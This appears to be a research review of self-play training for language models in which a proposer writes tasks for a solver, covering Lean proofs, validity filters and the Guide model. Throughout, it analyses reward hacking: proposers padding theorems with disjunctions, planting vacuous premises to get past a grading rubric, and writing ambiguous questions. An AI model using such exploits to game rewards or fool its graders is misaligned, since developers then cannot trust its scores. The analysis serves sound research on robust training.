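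Ambiguous questions can still divide several solvers. If a question has two readings and each of three solvers is equally likely to choose either, the votes split three quarters of the time and the average disagreement score is 0.43. A clear question that all three solvers get right scores 0, however much effort it takes, and so does a question on which all three make the same mistake. The proposer stops benefiting from ambiguity only if the solvers tend to favour the same reading. Selvendran and Zhang report rising disagreement and better benchmark scores, but not how many questions were valid, so the proposer may have been writing harder questions, vaguer ones or both.

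## Can the reward still be gamed when every answer is formally proved?

Votes and model judges can mark a wrong answer as right. A proof checker such as Lean rules this out. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one. Every step must follow, by one of a fixed list of rules, from Lean's axioms, the theorem's premises or an earlier result. These rules can't lead from true statements to a false one, so Lean can't accept a proof of a false theorem as long as the kernel has no bugs and the axioms don't contradict each other.

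Formal proof removes most of the substitutes for difficulty described earlier. The proposer writes only a statement, so it can't supply a wrong reference answer. A formal statement has one exact meaning, so it can't be ambiguous. A false statement has no proof, so its solve rate is zero and it earns nothing under a cut-off. But padding is still possible, because a provable statement can be needlessly complicated.

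### A valid proof of a useless theorem

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Propose, Solve, Verify* that formal verification provides a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". They use Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. Their proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input.

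A verifier is sound if every answer it accepts is correct. Test suites are not sound. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a task to recognise prime numbers whose only test is the number 3. A program that returns true for 3 and false for everything else passes. Verus would reject that program, if Verus itself works correctly.

Because verification is sound, the solver can't earn any reward with a wrong proof. When Wilf and colleagues removed this protection by training the solver on all its attempts, including those that failed verification, its success rate on a set of 274 problems was 31.82 per cent, compared with 65.63 per cent for the full method.

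But a sound verifier doesn't check whether a task was worth setting. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the theorem "if a whole number *n* is both even and odd, then *n* = 7", which is true only because no whole number is both even and odd.

The claim of a non-exploitable signal therefore holds only for the solver's reward. Wilf and colleagues did not test the proposer's side, because their proposer has no reward and its parameters never change. Its prompt contains twelve earlier problems, labelled by how often the solver solved them, and an instruction to write one that is easy, medium, hard or impossible. The full method scored an average of 43.31 over three benchmarks. Removing the difficulty labels lowered this to 40.87, and always showing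 the same examples, which made the proposals less varied, lowered it to 38.71. Asking only for hard problems gave 41.66, so an even mix of difficulties worked better.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows mathematically how a solver could prove more and more theorems without learning much. Chen and Li represent all theorems as points in a network and link those that any solver of a given kind would prove at nearly the same rate. The proposer moves from known theorems to neighbouring ones. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

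That growth might consist of minor, closely related results, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li note that in Minimo, an earlier self-play system for mathematics, the proposer's theorems became longer and more complicated instead of deeper. They therefore propose a second measure, which also counts the theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. Two solvers that can each prove six theorems may score very differently if one solver's theorems all lie in the same cluster.

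### Four safeguards in an earlier theorem prover

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) already used several checks on the proposer in addition to the proof checker. Its Self-play Theorem Prover is one model that acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has proved, its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof. It then writes a related theorem. The proposer learns by imitating its earlier proposals that passed a series of filters, rather than from a numerical reward.

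The first filter keeps theorems with a solve rate above zero and at most one quarter. The second requires the solver's proof to use the lemma, which excludes theorems unrelated to the starting material. The third is meant to stop the proposer from making theorems artificially hard. It removes the fifth of theorems with the lowest ratio of shortest proof length to statement length, so a long statement with a short proof is likely to be cut.

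After the filters, Dong and Ma weight the remaining theorems for the proposer's training. They argue that if each theorem counted only on its own merits, the proposer could end up writing a single kind. They therefore choose the weights so that the mix of topics resembles that of the theorems the solver hasn't yet proved in a target collection.

A weakness of the elegance filter is that its threshold is relative. Suppose 80 out of 100 theorems have bloated statements and the lowest ratios. The filter removes 20 of them, so 60 of the remaining 80, or three quarters, are still bloated. The filter slows the drift towards bloated theorems but can't stop it if the difficulty requirement keeps favouring them.

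The Self-play Theorem Prover proved 28.5 per cent of a collection of about 89,000 statements, roughly double the previous best result. Dong and Ma explain the advantage with figures from one stage of training in Isabelle, another proof checker. Only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded, which gave the solver almost nothing to learn from, but it proved at least 47 per cent of the proposer's theorems. These results support the method as a whole but don't measure how much each safeguard contributed.

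### Multiplying difficulty by quality

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Dong and Ma co-wrote, adds a third role, the Guide. This model scores how useful and how clear each proposed theorem is. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs.

Bailey and colleagues used a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems, from school to undergraduate mathematics. They had removed problems that other models found easy or judged to be false. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem. For each target it hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. The solver then trains on the correct proofs, leaving out problems it solves more than half the time.

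The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = solve-rate term × Guide score.

The solve-rate term is 1 − *s*, but it is zero if all eight attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. The Guide compares the proposed theorem with its target and gives it three ratings: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. Its score is

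relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. The highest possible score is 8, and since the lowest solve rate that earns a reward is one in eight, the highest possible reward is 8 × 7/8 = 7.

These invented examples assume that none of the theorems is among the easiest in its batch and that none has unnecessary premises.

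| Proposed theorem | Guide score | Solve rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, simple conclusion, hard | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 1/8 | 6.1 |
| Directly useful, simple conclusion, moderate | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4/8 | 3.5 |
| Possibly useful, several closely related alternatives | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 1/8 | 3.5 |
| Directly useful, several unrelated alternatives | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues averaged quality and difficulty, which let a difficult but unsolvable question earn a good reward. If the two scores are multiplied instead, difficulty can't make up for a quality score of zero, but it can still make up for mediocre quality, as the third row shows. A somewhat cluttered theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns as much as a clean one that it proves half the time.

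### What the proposer wrote without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues repeated the training without the Guide's score, so the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate. Everything else stayed the same, including the proposer's access to the unsolved targets. The share of its conclusions that were disjunctions, meaning several claims joined by "or", rose over time to more than 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent in the target set. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the target set's average length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the target set's.

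A small example shows how disjunctions lower the solve rate. For every whole number *n*, *n*² + *n* is even, because it equals *n*(*n* + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Suppose the solver proves this nine times in ten. The proposer could turn it into a longer theorem:

For every whole number *n*, either *n*² + *n* is odd, or *n*² + *n* + 1 is even, or *n*² + *n* is divisible by 3, or *n*² + *n* is even.

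The simplest way to prove a statement like this is to choose one of the claims and prove it. The first three are false when *n* is 1, so only the last is true for every *n*. If the solver picks a claim at random and proves the right one nine times in ten, its success rate is 0.9/4, or about 0.23. This raises the proposer's average reward under 1 − *s* with a cut-off from 0.10 to 0.64.

The longer theorem adds no mathematics. It claims less than the shorter one and follows immediately from it, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The solver can learn to recognise the useful claim among the false ones, but this skill is unlikely to help it prove a target theorem. Once the solver has learned this, the proposer can add more claims, just as it can add more sums to a padded calculation.

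Disjunctions may also help the proposer avoid false theorems, which earn nothing. Suppose each claim it writes has an independent 30 per cent chance of being true. A theorem with one claim is true 30 per cent of the time, but a theorem that joins four such claims with "or" is true 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, of the time. This could explain a result that surprised Bailey and colleagues. Without the Guide, the proposer produced many more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, yet the solver proved fewer of the targets.

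This is some of the clearest evidence that a proposer can game a difficulty reward, because the two runs differed only in the reward and Lean confirmed every proof. The problem also appeared late enough that a shorter experiment could have missed it. The number of solvable theorems began to rise sharply after about 4 million attempts. Each round involves between 27,000 and 53,000 attempts, depending on how many targets remain unsolved, so the rise began between the 75th and the 150th round.

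### How much did the Guide help?

Bailey and colleagues compared four versions of the proposer with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the targets. To estimate how many targets each method would eventually prove, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share proved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)ᴮ).

Here *C* is the number of attempts, *R*₀ is the share proved at the start, *C*mid sets the curve's position, and *B* sets its steepness. As *C* grows, the curve approaches its ceiling, *A*.

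| Proposer | Sees an unsolved target? | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Solve-rate term × Guide score | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Solve-rate term | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen | Yes | None | Worse than both trained versions above, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No target and no Guide | No | Solve-rate term | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

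The difference between the first two ceilings is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full method's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by 1.1 points (one standard deviation), and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap is slightly larger, but if both ceilings have independent errors of 1.1 points, the error in their difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. The refitting also doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

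The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, so the ceilings aren't the only evidence that the Guide helps. But the benefit is small. Bailey and colleagues report that the full method's ceiling is 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The Guide accounts for well under half of that difference, whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target appears to matter more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the target and the Guide, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the method lost its whole advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer's prompt asked for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, so many of its theorems may have been irrelevant to the targets. This failure is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than the disjunctions are. No version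 kept the Guide but removed the target, because the Guide needs a target to judge relevance.

In this experiment, training the proposer on a flawed reward worked better than freezing it, even though the trained proposer drifted into disjunctions. The frozen proposer couldn't learn to game the reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that proposer wrote, which left the solver with less useful practice.

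Lean also limits the damage done by a proposer that games its reward. When a majority vote decides which answer counts as correct, a bad question can teach the solver a wrong answer. With Lean, the solver trains only on valid proofs, and it also practises on the targets in every round. A useless theorem mostly wastes computing time that could have gone to better practice. This may be why the version with no target and no Guide ended up level with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of collapsing.

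Bailey and colleagues looked for signs that the Guide's preferred theorems were useful. Among the last 300 targets that the full method proved, as the solver came closer to proving a target, the theorems written for it were more often suitable for training. Useful theorems would produce this pattern, but so would general progress in a branch of mathematics, which would make both the target and its practice theorems easier to prove.

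They also compared the full method with the Self-play Theorem Prover on the same targets, and the full method pulled ahead after about a million attempts. But the two systems train their solvers differently, and the Self-play Theorem Prover builds on proved theorems instead of unsolved ones, so the comparison doesn't show that a Guide works better than Dong and Ma's filters.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. This comparison is useful for gauging progress in training, but the smaller model had by then made roughly a thousand or more attempts at each target.

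### Rules written after reading the bad theorems

Bailey and colleagues, rather than the Guide, found the problem with disjunctions. They did a long test run, read the proposer's theorems, identified flaws and changed the Guide's instructions so that theorems with those flaws would score lower. Under the final instructions, two or three unrelated claims joined by "or" count as high complexity, which reduces the score to zero.

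The small share of disjunctions in the final run therefore shows that a model can enforce a rule once people have written it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model with only general instructions to prefer good mathematics would have noticed the problem. The number of targets proved is a fairer test of the Guide, because the rubric doesn't refer to that number.

Rules of this kind leave room for exploits that nobody has seen yet. In the logic that Lean proofs normally use, "A or B" means the same as "if A is false, then B is true". A proposer could therefore avoid the word "or" and write:

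If *n*² + *n* is not even, then *n*² + *n* is divisible by 3.

This theorem is true only because *n*² + *n* is always even, so the premise never holds. Read literally, the rubric gives it full marks for simplicity, because the conclusion is a single short claim, and for having no redundant premises, because the proof needs the premise. The Guide might still give it a low score for relevance, since it is instructed to mark down trivial theorems. A proposer could make the triviality harder to detect by hiding the contradiction among several complicated premises.

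Bailey and colleagues do not report that their proposer did this. Their statistics on the proposed theorems, the share of disjunctions and the length of the conclusions, would not reveal an exploit in the premises. The Guide's average score stayed high throughout training, but it would not reveal such an exploit either, because a theorem that exploits the Guide also scores highly.

Other setups may need other rules. The rubric gives no relevance credit to a theorem that merely renames the variables in its target, and copying became a serious problem when *CompassPlay* rewarded a proposer differently.

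The Guide doesn't change during training. Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it beforehand on 2,048 examples, mainly to make it give its ratings in a readable format. They expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training it on the solver's progress, for example by teaching it to give high scores to theorems whose targets the solver proved soon afterward.

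## Is it enough to filter out invalid tasks?

Lean rejects every false theorem, yet Bailey and colleagues' proposer still earned rewards for useless true ones. Few self-play systems have a check as strict as Lean, though, and Pu and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the others need one. They think developers put too much effort into reward formulas, and that self-play is kept from collapsing by the validity filter, which decides which proposed tasks may enter the training pool.

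### Seven combinations of rewards and filter

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write short Python programs and predict their outputs. Their filter resembles Zhao and colleagues' checks and runs each program twice, with a ten-second limit.

Pu and colleagues varied whether the filter was on, whether the solver earned its reward for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts, and whether the proposer's difficulty reward used the true outputs. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations, including all four without the filter.

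To find out how much of the trouble came from Python itself, they repeated the runs in a tiny language with 15 operators. A typical expression looks like this:

`ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y))`

The expression means "if x is greater than y, subtract y from x, otherwise multiply them", so the output for x = 5 and y = 2 is 3. The language has no random numbers, decimals or side effects, and the model did not encounter it in earlier training. The filter accepts an expression only if it has a value for all 25 pairs of whole numbers between −2 and 2. This excludes `DIV(x, y)`, because y can be zero.

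| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | Three combinations | Three combinations | 67–71% | about 60% |
| Off | True outputs | True outputs | under 1% | about 53% |
| Off | Models' own answers | True outputs | under 1% | about 53% |
| Off | True outputs | Models' own answers | under 1% | below 53% |
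| Off | Models' own answers | Models' own answers | under 1% | 18% |

In Python, even a solver that never saw a true output learned to predict outputs well when invalid tasks were filtered out. Every combination of rewards failed without the filter.

In the tiny language, solvers that earned their reward from true outputs didn't collapse, so the claim that no reward can replace the filter holds only for Python. Pu and colleagues say the language's own rules already do what the filter does in these runs. But the unfiltered solvers didn't improve, while the filtered ones gained about 7 points. With 150 test expressions per run, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so that gain is weak evidence, but the fall to 18 per cent is far too large to be chance.

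### Two routes to collapse

Comparing the languages separates two causes. In Python, an unfiltered pool can fill up with programs whose output changes from run to run, so a solver rewarded for matching the "true" output is partly rewarded for luck. Programs in the tiny language always give the same output, which explains why solvers with access to true outputs survived there.

The other cause applies in both languages. A solver that is rewarded when its answers to the same task agree can settle on wrong answers, as Ye and colleagues' solver did when it answered 1 to almost every task.

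When the solver's reward depended on agreement, this second kind of collapse happened sooner if the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer concentrating on clean programs, where the solver can come to agree with itself fastest, whether or not it is right. Ambiguous programs would make its answers vary more and slow this down. A developer who improves only the proposer's reward could therefore make training fail earlier.

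### How much leakage can the loop stand?

Pu and colleagues also tested a deliberately leaky filter, which admitted every valid program and each invalid one with a fixed probability. At 5 per cent leakage, the solver's agreement with itself on training tasks exceeded its accuracy by a margin that grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks barely changed, falling from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. It was still 65.1 per cent at 20 per cent leakage, but only 0.4 per cent at 40 per cent leakage.

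A broader average would have hidden this. Pu and colleagues also scored the models on a mixture that included easier tasks and tasks from other areas. At 40 per cent leakage, that score was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3 per cent.

In another run, they kept the filter tight for 150 steps and then let 5 per cent of invalid programs through. After 300 more steps, accuracy was 42.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent in a run whose filter stayed tight. They conclude that developers shouldn't loosen the filter even once training is stable. But letting the same share through from the start had barely lowered accuracy, and it's hard to see why 150 steps with a tight filter would make a model more fragile. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

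### Did the proposer learn to exploit its reward?

The experiments show what happens to a solver when bad tasks reach it, but not whether the proposer learned to write more of them. All seven combinations train the proposer, so no run shows how many invalid programs an untrained one would write.

The leak rate doesn't answer this either. If a share *b* of the proposals is invalid and the filter admits a share ε of those, invalid tasks make up

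*b*ε / (1 − *b* + *b*ε)

of everything it admits. At 40 per cent leakage, that is about 15 per cent if 30 per cent of proposals are invalid, and about 78 per cent if 90 per cent are. The sudden failure between 20 and 40 per cent leakage could mean that the proposer shifted towards invalid programs. It could also mean that the solver tolerates a certain amount of contamination and then fails.

Pu and colleagues favour the first reading. They cite a mathematical result that, for a fixed collection of tasks, a noisy verifier makes a model worse only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Their leaky filter accepted every valid program and 40 per cent of invalid ones, which is far from that threshold. They infer that leaked tasks change what the proposer writes next, which lets in still more bad tasks. This is plausible, but the result concerns errors in marking answers, and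 their filter makes errors in admitting tasks, so its error rates can't be compared directly with the threshold.

A rising proposer reward wouldn't prove exploitation in these runs. Once the solver gets everything wrong, a proposer with the reward 1 − *s*, calculated from true outputs, earns close to the maximum for any task, so its reward rises without any change in its tasks. Because all its proposals now earn about the same, training no longer steers it toward any particular kind of task.

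The runs may also have been too short for slow exploits to develop. Pu and colleagues used one 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps. If the solver made eight attempts at each of 128 proposals per step, plus its own practice, that comes to roughly 800,000 attempts. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the drift towards disjunctions came with a surge in provable theorems that began after about 4 million attempts. Pu and colleagues' settings also list a single random seed for deciding which invalid programs leak through, and it would take several to tell whether the timing of a 5 per cent leak matters so much.

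Their evidence therefore strongly supports the conclusion that, in Python, contaminated data is enough to destroy this kind of training, whatever the reward. It is much less informative about proposers that game their rewards with valid tasks, because none of the seven combinations was designed to detect such gaming.

### Stable training runs out of usable tasks

With a tight filter, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks came in, then more slowly until about step 440 while it practised on old ones, and then it stagnated. By the end, only about 0.7 per cent of proposals were entering the task pool, or roughly one per step.

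Pu and colleagues call this the proposer-capacity ceiling. A looser filter didn't raise it. The share of proposals that entered the pool stayed flat up to 20 per cent leakage, and the tightest filter gave the best scores. They conclude that the main obstacle was difficulty, since a task enters the pool only if it also suits the solver's current ability. They suggest planning the sequence of tasks differently or occasionally adding outside tasks.

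In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes each optimisation problem as a mathematical formulation, a program and a story. Over 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts at 55.7 per cent of the proposals that had passed verification. It succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 32.3 per cent, so the solver could learn from fewer than a third of the verified proposals.

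### Counting failures only when the answer checks out

Pu and colleagues present their filter as a way of controlling the solver's training data. Lai and colleagues also build the check into the proposer's reward. Their proposer writes a problem together with its answer, and earns

*V* × (1 − *s*),

where *V* is 1 if the pair passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The solver's failures count in the proposer's favour only when the problem is valid, so the formula needs no cut-off at zero, and a valid problem that defeats all ten attempts earns the full reward of 1.

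Indefinite integrals suit this method because differentiating a function is mechanical, while reversing the process can be hard. The proposer receives a starting function and modifies it, and the derivative of the result becomes the problem. One published example starts from *x* − arctan *x*. Dividing it by 1 + *x*² and differentiating gives

(2*x* arctan *x* − *x*²) / (1 + *x*²)²,

and the solver has to find its way back. SymPy, a program for algebra, does the checking.

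The proposer learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. In the first 50 steps, validity rose from 30.6 to 65.2 per cent, but the valid problems became slightly easier, with the solver's success rate on them rising from 36.2 to 42.0 per cent. By step 200, validity had reached 75.5 per cent and the solver's success rate had dropped to 17.6 per cent. Multiplying the valid share by the solver's failure rate gives an average reward of about 0.20 at the start, 0.38 at step 50 and 0.62 at step 200. The first increase came entirely from validity and most of the second from difficulty. About a quarter of the proposals were still invalid at step 200, but these received no reward.

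Lai and colleagues tested the solver on problems from the MIT Integration Bee. The scores are the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Training | Competition | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 66.5 |
| The same, with the proposer's demonstration data added | 42.9 | 66.6 |
| R-Zero, third round | 30.5 | 62.0 |
| Lai and colleagues, first round | 45.4 | 69.4 |
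| Lai and colleagues, third round | 51.0 | 74.6 |

R-Zero did little better on the competition problems than the untrained model, reaching only 31.9 in its best round. This fits the idea that unchecked answers ruin self-play, but the check doesn't explain the whole 20.5-point difference between the two methods, because they also started with different data. Huang and colleagues designed R-Zero to start with none, whereas Lai and colleagues gave their proposer starting functions from a textbook and demonstrations by a DeepSeek model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the demonstration data reached 42.9 without a trained proposer, which accounts for 12.4 of the 20.5 points.

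The remaining 8.1 points also reflect three rounds of training without matched compute. After one round, the method was 5.85 points ahead of the same baseline across all integral tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 7.1, but it doesn't include variation between training runs, because Lai and colleagues trained only once per round. They compare complete systems and did not test their own method without the check. The rise in validity is better evidence for the check, since the proposer could get no reward without passing it.

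### When the verifier is a model

For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues replace SymPy with language models. While the proposer trains, DeepSeek V3.2 answers five yes-or-no questions about each problem, such as whether it is well posed, whether the solution is correct and whether it merely copies the starting problem. GPT-5.4 then checks the problems that the solver might train on. If the proposer learns to write bad problems that DeepSeek accepts, GPT-5.4 may still filter them out before they reach the solver, but the proposer will already have been rewarded for them.

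The solver's overall score rose from 56.8 to 69.0 per cent, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.6. The proposer and its two judges added only 1.4 points, against 4.3 for one round of the integral version. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge can accept subtle errors, underspecified problems and products of reward hacking. The method also depends on a judge far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model being trained, so it isn't clear how it would work for a frontier model.

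One of the paper's own showpieces illustrates what can pass as a harder problem. The starting problem gives two equations about the angles of a triangle and asks for

tan((*A* − *B*)/2) · tan(*C*/2).

The proposer added the condition that the sides *a* and *b* are in the ratio 13 to 15. The original equations already imply this ratio by the law of tangents, so the condition adds no information. It also gives away the solution, because the requested quantity equals (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), or −1/14. The problem is valid, and the untrained base model failed every sampled attempt at it.

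### What remains after the invalid tasks have gone

In *Questioning the Questions*, which documents the decline of R-Zero's questions, Li and colleagues also measured how much invalid tasks harm training. They had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, changing the difficulty as little as possible. A solver trained on the original set averaged 46.5 on seven mathematics benchmarks, hardly more than the untrained model's 46.2. A solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9, so the invalid questions had wiped out most of the benefit of training.

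R-Quest first teaches the solver to answer "invalid" when a question is flawed. If the solver gives that answer in more than half of nine responses, the proposer gets a negative reward and the question stays out of the pool. A second check compares each question with eight others from its batch and withholds the reward if any of them is the same type of problem. After ten rounds, R-Quest averaged 51.9, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6.

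Li and colleagues then removed each check in turn. Training collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline, and scores stayed above the base model's. Filtering for validity therefore prevented the collapse, but it didn't sustain progress by itself.

R-Quest's filter also made many errors. On held-out questions in round ten, its solver caught 86 per cent of the invalid ones, but the paper's figures imply that it also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. Valid questions can still have wrong labels. By round ten, well over 90 per cent of the proposer's questions were valid, but the majority vote gave the right answer to only 54.7 per cent of those.

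Even a perfect filter would not fix the needless length and repetition in Lai and colleagues' integrals. The paper prints two integrals that the base model failed to solve in any sampled attempt. In both, the proposer multiplied its starting function by another function and wrote out the product rule in full without simplifying. Each problem has the form *u*′*v* + *uv*′, so anyone who recognises the pattern under the roots and logarithms can immediately write down the answer, *uv*. Recognising the product rule is a real skill, but a proposer can make such problems longer indefinitely without adding a new idea. Only 102 of the 249 valid integrals from the first round were distinct, though repeats were likely because the proposer had ten tries at each starting function.

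These problems had some value as a whole. The integral solver's score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, rose from 62.4 to 68.2 per cent, but the validity check doesn't show which of the valid problems produced the improvement. *Test-Time Self-Play* likewise lists both invalid and uninformative problems as risks. Its developers filter for validity and also monitor whether the proposals are narrowing to a single family of programs.

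Training on valid tasks can even make a solver worse at the tasks it is meant for. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one model to both plant and fix bugs, with unit tests as the only verifier. They write that such tests "certify correctness but not realism". The model drifted towards planting difficult but unrealistic bugs, and it got better at repairing artificial bugs but worse at repairing those written by people.

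## Does it help to build tasks from documents or known solutions?

A validity filter checks a task after the proposer has written it. Developers can also make the proposer start from something already known to be true or possible, such as a passage of text, a working program or a state that an agent has reached. A task derived from it should have at least one correct answer. Plappert and colleagues used this approach for robot goals, Lai and colleagues for integrals, and Wei and colleagues for planted bugs.

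But the solver sees only the question the proposer wrote about the source, not the source itself. If the proposer leaves out something the answer depends on, the answer still exists, but the solver has to guess it.

### Questions about a passage the solver can't see

In *SPICE*, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical. It writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a question with a short free-form answer, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

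One published example starts from a passage that gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50 of training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it generated a problem about an alien planet whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The task was to calculate the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it is about 400 times as far away, or about 149.7 million kilometres. The closest answer option is 149.6 million.

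The later question is better practice, but it leaves out the Sun's diameter, which the proposer could read in the passage and the solver has to remember. Many models can remember it, and some may skip the geometry because they already know 149.6 million kilometres as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the question were about a less famous star, the solver would have to guess the diameter.

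The proposer's reward for a readable question is

exp(−(*s*(1 − *s*) − 0.25)² / 0.02),

which peaks at 1 when half of the eight attempts succeed. A question that the solver gets right half of the time earns 0.91 on average, and a blind guess between four options earns 0.68. If the solver can rule out two of the options and has to guess between the others, the reward is 0.91 again. A proposer could therefore do well by asking in which of four plausible years a village mill closed. Without the options, the solver would almost never name the right year, and the question would earn about 0.04.

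The proposer's instructions forbid much of this. They require questions that make sense without the document and tell the proposer to reject multiple-choice questions that take fewer than three steps of reasoning. But the reward doesn't enforce these instructions, because the system counts any question in the right format as valid. The system also doesn't separately check that the passage supports the reference answer.

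One experiment suggests that questions the solver could only guess at were uncommon, at least early on. *SPICE* gave the step-200 proposer's questions to later versions of the solver, whose success rate rose from 55 to 85 per cent. Practice can't improve blind guesses between four options, so the solver can have been guessing on at most about a fifth of these questions, unless it had memorised some of the facts. In the reverse test, the step-200 solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent on questions from later proposers. Either harder or more obscure questions could explain that fall.

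The developers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model without documents. Its average over eleven benchmarks was 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents and 35.8 before training. The documents helped, but removing them also removed a source of topics, so the result doesn't show how many invalid questions they prevented. The choice of documents also made a large difference. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, and with only general documents it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

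The reward formula mattered about as much as the documents. Replacing the formula with a fixed reward for any question that was neither trivial nor impossible lowered the overall average from 44.9 to 41.4. *SPICE* also lists a score of 40.7 for Zhao and colleagues' reward, but that row matches its separate *Absolute Zero* baseline on all eleven benchmarks, so it probably isn't a run of *SPICE* with only the reward changed.

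### Questions that the proposer's own search results can answer

A solver with a search engine can look up obscure facts. In Lu and colleagues' system, the proposer receives one of 50,000 answers taken from public question sets, searches Wikipedia and writes a question with that answer. For the answer Castle Drogo, it asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. The solver first found the architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then the castle.

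Simple rules reject questions that are very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. By default, a 32-billion-parameter model, which is larger than most of the solvers, must then answer the remaining questions using only the proposer's pages. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this document check, and also tested mixing unrelated pages into the material.

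| Version | General questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated pages | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one unrelated page | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four unrelated pages | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated pages | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. This is better evidence than the *SPICE* comparison that checking questions against their source helps, because the proposer could search for material in every version.

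The unrelated pages are meant to block an exploit that the plain check misses. If the proposer has found five biographies, it can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The checking model only has to compare five dates, but a solver with all of Wikipedia can't tell which five people the question is about. Extra pages make this risky for the proposer, because one of them might mention someone born earlier. The protection is only partial, since even if all four extra pages were biographies of random people, the original answer would still be correct five times in nine. The scores for questions that need several facts also rise and fall without a clear pattern, so some of the lead for four pages may be due to chance.

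Lu and colleagues print a real example of an ambiguous question. The proposer had to write a question with the answer Otis Williams, a founding member of the Temptations, and wrote only "Temptations singer". The proposer's search results began with his biography, so a model reading them would naturally choose him. In the two printed attempts, one solver answered David Ruffin, another member of the group, and the other answered Otis Williams. The reward has no cut-off, so such a question earns the maximum if all five of the solver's attempts fail.

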